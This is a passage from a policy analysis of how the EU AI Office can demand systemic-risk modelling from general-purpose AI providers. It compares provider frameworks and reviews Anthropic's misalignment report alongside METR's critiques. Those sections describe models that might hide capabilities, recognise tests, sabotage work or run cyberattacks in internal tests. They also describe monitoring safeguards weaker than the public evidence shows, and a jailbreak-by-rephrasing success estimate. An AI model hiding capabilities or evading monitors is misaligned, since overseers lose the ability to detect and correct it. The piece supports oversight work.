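The common rules in Article 56(9) would be stronger because they would bind Meta as well as the signatories, but the Commission probably lost the option to adopt them when it accepted the Code. The Office could argue that it has to keep evaluating codes, so a later finding of inadequacy would restore that option. Even if a court agreed, the Commission would first have to declare that the Code, which it has told providers to rely on, is inadequate.

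Guidance is the more realistic substitute, because the Office could publish most of the clause sketched above without waiting for JTC 21. But guidance would not give providers a presumption of conformity.

### Delay, industry influence and lock-in

If prEN 18228 appears in March 2027, it will have taken 46 months from the first request. At the same pace, a standard for general-purpose models requested in January 2027 would arrive in November 2030, and the Commission would still have to assess and cite it. A short clause on documentation should take less time than a standard for a full risk management system, and the Code applies in the meantime. But skipping the formal vote to save time postpones unresolved comments to the next edition.

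Corporate Europe Observatory, the civil society organisation behind the complaint to the Ombudsman, argued that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. The Commission answered that, in a survey of JTC 21, more than half of the experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or academia. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the official membership list doesn't show professional affiliations, and one of the complainant's concerns was that consultants don't have to disclose their clients. The survey also doesn't measure how much drafting each expert does.

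The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and considered the Commission's review meaningful, but she also suggested ways to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The problem would be more acute for systemic risk, because the standard would apply to only about a dozen companies, and they employ many of the people who understand the subject. JTC 21 could not sensibly exclude these companies, but it could publish the names and employers of the people who drafted the clause on risk modelling.

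A standard could also lock in today's methods just as better ones appear, and providers that kept using the old ones would still benefit from the presumption of conformity. Member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation, but this is a slow way to keep up with research. It is safer to standardise the parts of a risk model that a reviewer needs whatever technique the provider uses. For example, a better way of estimating attackers' success would make the €160 million figure obsolete, but the provider would still have to explain where its figure of 80 attempts a year came from.

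## What providers do now

Until a European standard exists, providers' current practice is the most concrete evidence of how a company can model systemic risk. Signatories send their Model Reports to the AI Office, but the unredacted versions are not public, and the Code requires a published summary only where it is necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Everyone else has to rely on safety frameworks (a company's general rules), system cards (the tests and safeguards for a particular model) and risk reports (a company's case for how dangerous its models are). If none of these contains a sensitivity analysis, the provider may still have sent one to the Office.

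### Five questions for four providers

A reviewer can check whether any risk model sets out pathways to harm, names a method, states its assumptions, tests how much they matter and gives numbers. The table applies these checks to public documents from four signatories. For Anthropic, it covers one section of the company's *Risk Report* (2026), on misalignment (AI models acting on goals their developers did not intend). For the other three, it covers the 2025 safety frameworks that the Future of Life Institute compared with the Code.

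| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Risk Report, August 2026 | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 |
| Pathways | Yes, with an assessment of each | In outline | In outline | In outline |
| Method | An argument in numbered claims | Capability thresholds | Capability thresholds | Limits on test scores |
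| Assumptions | Some, mainly as limitations | A few, within the thresholds | A few, within the thresholds | Few |
| Sensitivity analysis | No heading for it | None | None | None |
| Numbers | Main claims are in words | For what counts as severe harm, not its probability | None for the probability of harm | For test scores, not for harm |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely on capability thresholds. A threshold describes an ability that would make severe harm more likely, such as helping a novice to create a known biological weapon. Each company tests its new AI models and adds safeguards before releasing any model that reaches a threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed GPT-5's test results in three categories of risk and concluded that one version had reached the "High" threshold. OpenAI then had outside testers attack the safeguards.

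This procedure shows what an AI model can do and whether safeguards are in place. The risk modelling happens earlier, when the provider sets the threshold, and the public documents describe the threshold in more detail than the reasoning behind it. In the hospital case, a provider might set its threshold at automated attacks on well-defended networks. Many hospitals are poorly defended, so a reader would want to know why the provider expects less capable AI models to be harmless.

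xAI's framework has the most numbers, but they are hard to connect to harm. One of its conditions for release is that the AI model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. Suppose an attacker can rephrase a refused question, and each version has an independent 5% chance of getting an answer. After 20 attempts, the attacker has a 64% chance of at least one answer. Whether that is dangerous depends on what the answer contributes to an attack, which only a pathway can show. The Future of Life Institute also points out that xAI doesn't explicitly define how it reaches a decision to release, and reserves the option of deciding that a model's benefits outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies.

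These documents don't all cover the four specified systemic risks either. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, but OpenAI doesn't include it in its three tracked categories, which are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's report analyses misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, but has no separate threat model for cyber offence or harmful manipulation. OpenAI and Anthropic must still model all four risks for the AI Office.

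A provider writing a framework from scratch can copy a template from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is based mainly on the Code and is in the public domain. One version sets a threshold for cyber offence at an AI model that succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. A short paragraph then explains that such a model could lower the barriers to sophisticated attacks and overwhelm existing defences. A provider that copied this passage would quantify the capability but describe the harm only in words.

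The template is stronger on updates. It commits the provider to a full reassessment when there is a material change in the assumptions behind its judgement that a risk is acceptable, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models. METR doesn't believe the template is state of the art.

### Surveys and ratings

*Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Stelling et al., 2025) compares the third draft of the Code with published documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the safety and security measures, it identifies relevant passages from at least five companies. This shows that most of these measures were already familiar to some companies. But the study didn't assess how good the companies' practices were, so a relevant passage doesn't show that a company did the work well. Risk modelling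 was also optional in that draft.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the quality of the safety frameworks that 12 companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. The criteria covered risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

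The authors all work at SaferAI, which develops its own risk modelling method, and would naturally favour criteria from industries that use such methods. The percentages also depend on the weights, and Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean that it manages a third of its risk. A framework records what a company promises, which may be more or less than it does. Still, the low median suggests that a typical framework lacks some of what an established risk manager would expect.

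The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, six of which concern risk assessment. The table shows the July 2026 grades for six of the companies.

| Company | Signed the Code | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | C+ | C | C |
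| Meta | No | D+ | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | D- | D | F |
| Mistral | Yes | F | F | F |

Meta refused to sign the Code but scored higher on risk assessment than two companies that signed it, so a signature is poor evidence that a provider's public risk assessment is good. Mistral, the leading European AI company, has the worst overall score of the nine.

However, the index can't show how well any provider models risk. The Future of Life Institute explains that OpenAI leads on risk assessment because it runs a broader set of evaluations and works with a variety of external testers. Those are strengths in testing, and testing can't replace a risk model. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the overall scores combine technical risk assessment with governance and transparency, so they don't establish how safely a particular model performs.

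### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic's August 2026 report comes closest to a structured risk model among the four public documents. It followed a Risk Report from February 2026 and, before that, a pilot from October 2025, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, put the risk of AI models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". The new report runs to 186 pages. Its misalignment section describes specific pathways to catastrophe and then defends eight claims, among them:

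- Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they hide.
- Severe misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about, and that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, is very unlikely.
- If a model is misaligned in ways that Anthropic knows about, or only in certain situations, safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe.
- The analysis of possible threats is sufficient.

A critic can challenge each of these claims separately, as with the cells of the hospital table. The report also lists four limitations, including that AI models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

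That limitation affects how strong a conclusion the combined evidence can support. Anthropic supports its claim about unknown, pervasive misalignment with four lines of evidence, such as experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones. Each supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but Anthropic takes them together to support "very unlikely". This works if the lines of evidence would fail for different reasons. For example, two checks that each miss a misaligned model one time in five would both miss it 4% of the time if their failures were unrelated, but 20% of the time if both failed because the model recognised that it was being tested. A sensitivity analysis would examine this shared weakness without needing precise numbers.

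Anthropic devotes about nine pages to hidden capabilities and only two to whether its analysis of threats is sufficient. Two pages is a thin defence of the claim that no important pathway is missing. Anthropic's public argument is the most structured of any provider's, but the post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes its other two threat models, for automated research and for chemical and biological weapons, as less formalised.

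Anthropic has already had to revise its conclusions in response to events. It raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August, after its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It also downgraded its February verdict on biological risk. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had switched off the filters meant to block help with biological weapons for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. A risk model that relies on such filters has to assume that they are running. This case is a good reason to write down even an assumption that seems so obvious, which somebody can check by looking at the system's settings.

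### What METR found, and what it could not see

METR has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's risk arguments. In March 2026, it found problems with the reasoning and analysis in a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developers' work (METR, 2026). Anthropic had sent METR a revised version less than three weeks after the date of the original. In May, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, and again expected changes to the public text (METR, 2026). A provider can therefore improve a risk argument quickly once an outsider shows where it is weak.

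In their October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed with the August report, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low in July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the AI models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

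In effect, Jurkovic and colleagues carried out a qualitative sensitivity analysis. They asked which parts of the argument the conclusion depended on, and found that it would be much weaker without the model's limited capabilities. A more capable model could lack those limits within months, whereas safeguards might continue to work, so Anthropic can't simply apply the verdict to its next release. The reviewers reached this result without a new experiment or a numerical model.

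For the October 2026 review, the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could examine the reasoning but not independently check the evidence. A year earlier, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had also answered METR's questions in writing and in conversation. Anthropic could veto or redact the October 2026 review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments.

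Readers of the public report could see even less. Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version, and these led the reviewers to think that its monitoring, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the published evidence suggested. For the same reason, the table of public documents at the start of this comparison may make a provider look better or worse than it is.

In October 2026, Anthropic started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish all its safety evidence, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

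The first result shows how much access to internal information can matter. Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research is AI progress at twice the pace from before AI began to speed up the work. In August, Anthropic judged that it had not reached this threshold, though it was less sure than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on a private version of the report and extensive internal data. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold.

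METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. As in the port example, the estimate is so close to the limit that the verdict depends on how the provider measures and what it assumes. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers can't repeat most of the analysis behind METR's judgement.

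### What practice can prove

Providers will find it hard to argue that something is impossible once a competitor has done it. Anthropic has set out pathways and numbered claims for misalignment, a risk with almost no historical data, and has let outsiders criticise them in public. This is good evidence that providers can make a structured argument about loss of control, even though no numerical baseline is available. Outside review is also feasible at more than one company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Smaller providers could still object to the cost, since a 186-page report would burden Mistral more than Anthropic.

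A stronger method at one company can also raise expectations of the rest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "race to the top". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Amodei argued that a company at the frontier can raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible. This argument has some force for risk modelling, because the AI Office can compare one provider's few paragraphs on loss of control with a competitor's eight claims, and ask the first provider how it knows that it has covered the same ground.

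But practice can also get worse. Mowshowitz lists several of Nathan Calvin's criticisms of Anthropic, including that the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy abandoned commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Calvin also objected that the separate framework Anthropic published to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, had no binding rules on internal use of AI models. Anthropic praised SB 53 for leaving developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. He may be right, but either way, a benchmark based only on what the leading company does would have changed with its policy.

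METR could criticise Anthropic's argument in detail because Anthropic had written it down in detail. A provider that published three vague paragraphs would give reviewers less to criticise. Providers will learn to write less if regulators punish gaps in detailed risk models but overlook providers that don't have one.

The public frameworks don't include sensitivity analysis, which could mean that it is impractical or only that nobody has insisted on it. Impracticality would be a reason not to require it, but the METR review makes that explanation unlikely for a qualitative version. Agreement among providers doesn't settle the matter either, because the state of the art goes beyond best practice. If every provider adopted METR's template, its contents might become best practice, but in METR's view they would still fall short of the state of the art.

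*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that new safety practices at frontier AI companies are often inconsistent with established risk management and may undermine it. Capability thresholds are a plausible example. They help a company decide when to add safeguards, but a company that assumes a model below the threshold is safe has not considered how likely harm is.

Jan and Charbel argue in *A call for better risk modelling* that even the state of the art in AI risk modelling has severe flaws and that too few people work on it. If they are right, a provider could meet Measure 3.3 with a method that everyone knows is poor, as long as no better one existed. That would be a reason to improve the methods and leave wide safety margins, but it wouldn't justify using a method worse than the state of the art.

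### The case for practice as the benchmark

One could still argue that providers' current practice is the only workable benchmark. Experts haven't agreed on a method, and nobody has validated one for catastrophic risks. A research paper shows what a few specialists can do with a chosen scenario and plenty of time, while a provider has to assess several risks before each major release. Practice shows which methods work under those conditions. The AI Office can also observe practice directly by comparing about a dozen companies' files, without having to judge academic disputes.

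When Anthropic explained its support for the Code, it made the related argument that safety practices should be visible to the public without making companies less agile. It also described the Code's mandatory frameworks as building on its own Responsible Scaling Policy. It did not argue that company practice should define the state of the art. But if the rules partly grew out of company policies, it is natural to look to those policies when the rules are vague.

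This argument is persuasive about feasibility. The AI Office would be unwise to demand a method that no provider has managed to use, at least without a trial and time to adopt it. The argument is much less persuasive about how high the standard should be, because the companies under supervision would be setting the standard for their own supervision. There are so few of them that they could keep it low without coordinating, since each would only have to notice that no competitor was testing its assumptions. Industry already has considerable influence over the rules. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes self-regulation as central to the AI Act and finds that industry participation significantly shaped the Code.

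A benchmark based on providers' current practice would not give them clear notice either. The most relevant practice is described in the Model Reports, which are confidential, so Mistral, for example, can't read OpenAI's. If the AI Office judged one provider against another's report, the first could not know the standard in advance, just as with an unpublished expert method. If the Office used only published documents, providers could lower the benchmark by publishing less.

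## What the AI Office can require in risk modelling documentation

The AI Office can read every Model Report, although competitors can't read one another's. If a reviewer finds that the risk modelling in a report isn't detailed enough, the Office needs a legal basis for requiring more. It can use both the Code and the Act if the provider has signed the Code, but only the Act otherwise.

### What reaches the Office, and when

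The Office first receives the Framework, a signatory's general account of how it manages systemic risk. The signatory must finalise it at least two weeks before releasing the AI model and give the Office access within five business days. The Framework must explain how the signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable, so the Office can learn the criteria before it sees the analysis.

The Model Report is due by the time of release. Under Measure 7.7 of the Code (Future of Life Institute copy), signatories may redact it only where national security laws require them to. They may send it up to 15 business days late if the Office considers them to be acting in good faith and they immediately provide an interim report. The interim report must explain why the company considers the risk acceptable, but it can leave out the results of the risk modelling. An AI model could therefore be on the market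 for three weeks before the Office sees any of the pathways to harm that the company modelled.

| Document | When the Office gets it | What it must contain on risk modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Model Report: reasons for proceeding (Measure 7.2) | At release, even in an interim report | Why the risk is acceptable, details of the safety margin, and what would undermine the justification |
| Model Report: risk analysis (Measure 7.3) | At release or up to 15 business days later | The results, some assumptions, and any other information relevant to understanding the results |
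| Internal records (Measure 10.1) | On request | Key decisions and the reasons for choosing a method |
| Technical documentation (Article 53 and Annex XI) | On request | Nothing specific |
| Answers to a request for information (Article 91) | By the deadline in the request | Whatever the Commission needs to assess compliance |

Measure 7.3 gives the Office much more material on model evaluations than on risk modelling. For each relevant evaluation, the signatory must explain how it ran and scored the tests and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and the Office can ask for more. For risk modelling, the signatory must provide "a description of the results". The measure doesn't list the spreadsheet used to produce the results, workshop notes or individual experts' estimates.

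The Office can get some of this under Measure 10.1, which contains two lists. The first covers detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, integration into AI systems, evaluations and safety mitigations, but not risk models. Signatories must keep these descriptions for at least 10 years after release. The second list covers the processes, measures and key decisions in a signatory's risk assessment, along with its justification for choosing a method. Signatories may keep these records in different places and compile them when the Office asks. The 10-year rule appears directly after the first list, so it's unclear whether it also applies to the second.

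The Act's own documentation duty also applies to non-signatories, but it does little to help the AI Office obtain a risk model. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that providers must draw up technical documentation, keep it up to date and provide it to the Office. For models with systemic risk, the AI Act's *Annex XI* requires descriptions of evaluation strategies and results, adversarial testing and system architecture. The Annex mentions "rationale and assumptions" only in connection with design choices. Its list is a minimum, so the Office could argue that it can also require a risk model, but a provider could reply that legislators would have mentioned such an important document.

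### What a request for information must state

*Article 91* allows the European Commission to request the documentation that a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". A signatory's Model Report arguably counts as Article 55 documentation, because the signatory uses the Code to comply with that article. The spreadsheets and notes behind the report are more likely to be additional information, so the Commission must be able to show why it needs them.

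A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and indicate the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before sending the request. It can send one before formal proceedings open, because *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to use its investigative powers at that stage.

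These rules closely resemble Article 18 of Regulation 1/2003, which lets the Commission demand "all necessary information" when it investigates cartels and other breaches of competition law. The Commission has had its Article 91 power only since August 2026, so the competition cases are the best guide to how the EU courts would interpret it.

In the leading case, the Commission suspected several cement companies of sharing markets and coordinating prices. In March 2011 it sent HeidelbergCement a 94-page questionnaire about transactions in twelve member states over ten years. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the decision requesting this information because its reasons were too vague. The Commission must state the purpose of a request clearly enough for the company and the court to judge whether the information is necessary, though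 it doesn't have to reveal all its evidence or provide a precise legal analysis. The court expected more precision because the Commission had started its inspections more than two years before it sent the questionnaire. Clifford Chance's *EC competition law requests for information after the CJEU's Cement judgments* (2016) predicted that the rulings would limit informal requests as well as formal ones.

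The AI Office will often be in a similar position, since it will already have read the Model Report and perhaps discussed it with the provider. A request whose only stated purpose is "to assess compliance with the AI Act" would therefore be vulnerable to legal challenge. The Office would do better to name the risk, the duty and the gap in the report, for example that the provider calls a cyberattack unlikely without showing what would stop the attackers. However, the Office probably doesn't need to suspect an infringement. A competition request has to identify a suspected infringement, but Article 91 refers only to assessing compliance, which includes routine supervision.

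The judges left HeidelbergCement's other complaints undecided. Advocate General Wahl, whose opinions advise the court but don't bind it, considered similar complaints in a parallel case about another cement company, Buzzi Unicem. *Opinion of Advocate General Wahl* (2015) concluded that the Commission can require only information the company already has, although the company may have to compile it. The more serious the suspected infringement, the more work the Commission can expect. But it can't demand so much clerical work that the company is in effect building the Commission's case. Wahl criticised almost 30 pages of formatting instructions and templates, and a requirement to convert local currencies into euros, which the Commission's own staff could have done.

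Wahl also thought that information was not "necessary" if it was public or the Commission already had it, according to Chillin'Competition's *On the Commission's powers to request information (II)* (2015), whose author had represented one of the cement companies. If a court followed Wahl, the Office could expect a provider to do substantial work on a risk as severe as a biological attack, but not to copy test results from its Model Report into a new template.

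The right against self-incrimination also limits what the Office can ask. In competition cases, companies must answer factual questions and hand over documents, even damaging ones, but the Commission can't force them to admit an infringement. Wahl argued that even a purely factual question can be improper if the answer would amount to an admission. If the same right applies under the AI Act, the Office can ask whether a provider has carried out a sensitivity analysis, because neither the Act nor the Code requires one by name, so answering "no" would not admit an infringement. Asking whether the provider assessed the risk of cyber offence at all is harder to justify, since "no" would come close to admitting a breach of Article 55. The Office could avoid this problem by asking for the assessment itself.

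### A three-sentence filing

Suppose that a signatory's Model Report contained only this on ransomware attacks against hospitals:

> A criminal group could use our model to help it attack a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. Building a working attack remains difficult, and our safeguards block most requests for help. We therefore consider serious harm unlikely and the risk acceptable.

The Office could ask for five things that this fictional filing lacks: the pathways, the method, the assumptions, a sensitivity analysis and numbers.

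### Pathways

The Office could begin by asking which steps lead from the AI model's help to injured patients, and which of those steps stops most groups. It has strong grounds to ask, because the Code defines risk modelling by its pathways, and a description of results without a pathway doesn't meet that definition. The filing mentions the model's help and the injured patients but none of the steps between them.

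Signatories have also agreed, under Measure 9.2, to report the chain of events that led to such an attack if their AI model was involved. They can therefore hardly argue that the Office has no use for the same kind of account beforehand.

The provider's best reply is that Measure 7.3 requires only a description of the results, and that the level of detail should be proportionate to the risk. This could justify summarising ten similar attacks in one pathway. It could also justify a shorter report from a small company, because the Code lets small and medium-sized signatories reduce the detail as far as their capacity requires. But it doesn't justify leaving out the pathway, especially for a specified systemic risk such as cyber offence.

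### A named method, with reasons

The AI Office can also ask which method the provider used and why the provider considers it at least state of the art. Measure 3.3 requires state-of-the-art methods, so a signatory that has complied should be able to name the one it used.

Measure 10.1 entitles the Office to a signatory's reasons for choosing its risk modelling methods. A signatory must keep track of its justification for choosing a best practice, a state-of-the-art method or a more innovative one if it "relies upon it for adherence" to the Code. This condition always holds for risk modelling, because Measure 3.3 requires methods that are at least state of the art.

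The provider might answer that it used "structured expert judgement" because little data exists. That answer gives a method and a reason, but the reason doesn't show that the method is at the forefront. The Office could ask which alternatives the provider considered and why it rejected them. But the Code sets no minimum quality for the justification, so the provider could argue that a paragraph is enough.

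The Office can't require a provider to use a particular risk modelling method. Neither the Code nor the Act prescribes one, and the Code's recital on innovation supports alternatives that are demonstrably at least as safe. If a reviewer would have preferred a Bayesian network, the Office can ask why the provider didn't use one, and the provider can answer that it had no data for the probability tables.

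### Assumptions

Measure 7.3 expressly requires signatories to explain their "uncertainties and assumptions" about the AI model's use and about how others will build it into AI systems. The Code's glossary defines "use" as use by the signatory "or other actors", which includes a criminal group. The assumption that the group has no expert therefore arguably concerns how the AI model would be used, since an expert would use it differently from a novice. The same goes for the assumption that the group has access only to the version with safeguards.

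The measure's wording covers other assumptions less clearly. For example, a provider might consider serious harm unlikely partly because it assumes that the victims, hospital staff, can fall back on paper records. To require the provider to document this assumption, the Office would have to rely on the measure's opening words, which require "any information relevant to understanding" the results, "including" the items on the list. The glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so the list isn't exhaustive. The assumption is relevant because readers need it to understand why the provider considers serious harm unlikely.

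The provider could object that the drafters chose which assumptions to mention and would have mentioned the rest if they had wanted them. Definitions like that of "including" are meant to prevent this kind of argument, so the Office has the better case for requiring any assumption on which the conclusion depends. Its case is much weaker for requiring a register of every assumption, with the evidence for each and the provider's confidence in it, because the provider could reasonably say that most entries wouldn't help anyone understand the result.

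### A sensitivity analysis

The Code requires one comparison that works like a sensitivity analysis, although no measure mentions the method. Under Measure 7.3, signatories must compare the systemic risks with safeguards in place against the risks "with the model fully elicited", meaning after technical work to bring out the AI model's full capabilities. In the filing, the provider relies on safeguards that block most requests for help, so the Office can ask how likely serious harm would be without them. If the provider replies that this wording concerns tests of the AI model, the Office can point out that the measure refers to a comparison of risks, not test scores.

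For other assumptions, the Office has to combine two measures. The safety margin in Measure 4.1 must allow for uncertainties in the sources of risk, the risk assessment and the effectiveness of safeguards. The measure gives the example of safeguards that someone has circumvented or deactivated, as when Anthropic switched off its biological weapons filters for some contractors' exchanges. Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to include details of the margin and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

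A provider can list those conditions properly only if it knows how much its conclusion depends on its assumptions. In the port example, the provider had varied the number of attempted attacks, so it could write that its justification would fail above 100 a year. The hospital provider would have to consider whether harm would remain unlikely if the group hired an expert. The conditions also need to be specific, because Measure 7.6 requires the signatory to update its Model Report when one of them occurs. A condition such as "if the threat changes significantly" would be of little use, since nobody could tell when it had been met.

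The provider has two good counter-arguments. The first is that it could set a generous margin by judgement, without varying anything in the risk model, for example by adding safeguards well before its AI model reaches a dangerous level of capability. The second is that Measure 7.2 concerns changes, whereas a sensitivity analysis also examines facts that are uncertain today, such as whether some ransomware groups already have experts. The Office can answer the second with Measure 4.1, which covers uncertainties in the assessment itself, but it has no complete answer to the first.

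The Office can probably require a signatory to explain what would change its conclusion and why its margin is wide enough. It can't require a particular technique or a separate document called "sensitivity analysis".

### Numbers

The Office would have most difficulty demanding a numerical probability, because Measure 3.4 allows the provider to write "unlikely" instead. The Office can still ask what the provider means by that word. If the provider uses a scale from "remote" to "likely", a reader needs to know how it distinguishes the levels, and the provider can explain this in words.

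The Office can more easily require numbers when a signatory defines the levels of risk at which it must act, which Measure 4.1 calls systemic risk tiers. The Code requires these tiers to be "measurable" for each of the four specified risks. Signatories must define them by the AI model's capabilities, such as the share of hacking tasks it can complete, so the Office can usually insist on measurement of capability but not of harm. Signatories may also include risk estimates in a tier. A provider that set a tier at €200 million of expected harm a year would then have to measure expected harm, and couldn't show that its AI model was below the limit by calling the risk "moderate".

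The Office can also ask for numbers that the provider already has. If the hospital provider's experts estimated a 3% to 20% chance of serious harm and the company reported only "unlikely", the range would help a reader understand the estimate. If the provider considers the figures rough notes, it could say so when it hands them over.

### An existing analysis and a new one

If the provider answers that it never considered what would happen if the group hired an expert, that could be a complete answer to a request for information. The Office would learn of a serious gap but still wouldn't have the analysis, and Article 91 probably doesn't allow it to order the provider to produce it. The article covers documents and information, and if Wahl's reading of the competition rule applies, a provider only has to supply what it already has.

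The boundary between compiling information and doing new analysis isn't always clear. If the provider's staff relied on assumptions when they wrote "unlikely", listing those assumptions is compiling information. Arranging workshop notes into a sequence of steps probably is too. Recruiting experts to estimate how often a gang with a hired specialist would succeed is new analysis, and so is rerunning a risk model with different inputs, even if it takes only an hour.

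For a signatory, the Code is the first basis for requiring new work. Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification, for example because its assessment appears materially inaccurate. The update must draw on a full new round of risk assessment, though the signatory can reuse the parts that are still appropriate. The Office's questions could provide those grounds. But the commitment is voluntary, and the Code gives the Office no power to issue orders.

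The Commission would have to base a binding measure on the Act. The obvious provision, Article 93, lets it request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 but omits Article 55, which contains the duty to assess systemic risk. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, summarises this power as covering a provider's obligations in general, but the article's wording is narrower.

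The Commission could argue that legislators can't have meant to let it correct a provider's technical documentation but not an assessment of catastrophic risk. That would be a strange choice, but a court would probably hesitate to extend Article 93 to an article that the legislators left out, because a provider that ignores a requested measure risks a fine. The Commission might also rely on Article 53's duty to cooperate, which Article 93 covers. But that duty is to cooperate with the Commission as it exercises its powers, and it doesn't obviously create a new power to order analysis.

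Article 93 also allows the Commission to request mitigation measures if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. New risk modelling doesn't fit well as a mitigation measure, because analysing a risk doesn't reduce it. The Code's glossary counts the Model Report among "governance mitigations", but risk modelling comes under a different commitment, and the glossary doesn't determine the meaning of the Act. The Commission would have a better case for requiring new modelling if it requested a safeguard and the provider needed the modelling to show that the safeguard was sufficient.

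The strongest basis is therefore Article 55(1)(b) itself. If the missing analysis means the provider has not assessed the risk, it is breaching the Act and must assess the risk to comply. The Commission would have to prove that breach, and *Article 101* lets it fine the provider if it does. Alternatively, if the provider's answers are insufficient, *Article 92* lets the Office evaluate the model. Its staff or outside experts could then test how much the model helps a skilled attacker and work out the consequences for the hospital scenario.

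### A provider that has not signed the Code

If Meta had submitted the three sentences about hospitals, the Office could not have cited any of the Code's measures against it. Meta does not have to give the Office a Model Report, a safety margin or a record of why it chose a method. Article 55(1)(b) still requires it to assess systemic risks and their sources, and Article 55(2), which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires it to "demonstrate" that its own means of compliance are adequate.

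The word "demonstrate" partly makes up for the missing measures, because the provider has to persuade the Commission. The filing does very little to show that Meta's assessment is adequate. To do that, Meta would have to explain how it reached "unlikely" by describing some kind of method and the main assumptions. The Office also has a fair case for requiring providers to describe pathways, since it's difficult to examine the sources of a risk without showing how they lead to harm. But "sources" is narrower than "pathways", and the provider could argue that it only needs to identify where the risk begins.

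The Office has a weak case for requiring a sensitivity analysis from a non-signatory. The Act doesn't require a safety margin or a list of conditions that would undermine the justification, so the Office could argue only that an assessment is inadequate if it ignores its main uncertainty. The Act doesn't require numbers either, so they are no easier to obtain from a non-signatory than from a signatory.

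According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, non-signatories may receive more requests for information and model access than signatories. Christoph adds that they will need to provide more detailed information. Meta could object that the Commission was using these requests to impose a voluntary code on a company that had refused to sign it. This objection would succeed against a request for "the safety margin required by Measure 4.1", but it would probably fail against a request to explain why Meta was confident in its conclusion, because the Commission has to assess whether Meta's approach is adequate and needs Meta's reasons to do so.

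The table shows how strong the Office's case is for each demand, first against a signatory and then against a non-signatory. The ratings apply when the risk is severe and any formal request states a precise purpose.

| Demand | Textual basis | Strength: signatory / non-signatory | Best counter-argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| The steps of each main pathway | Definition of risk modelling and Measure 7.3; for non-signatories, "sources" in Article 55 | Strong / fair | The Code requires only a description of the results |
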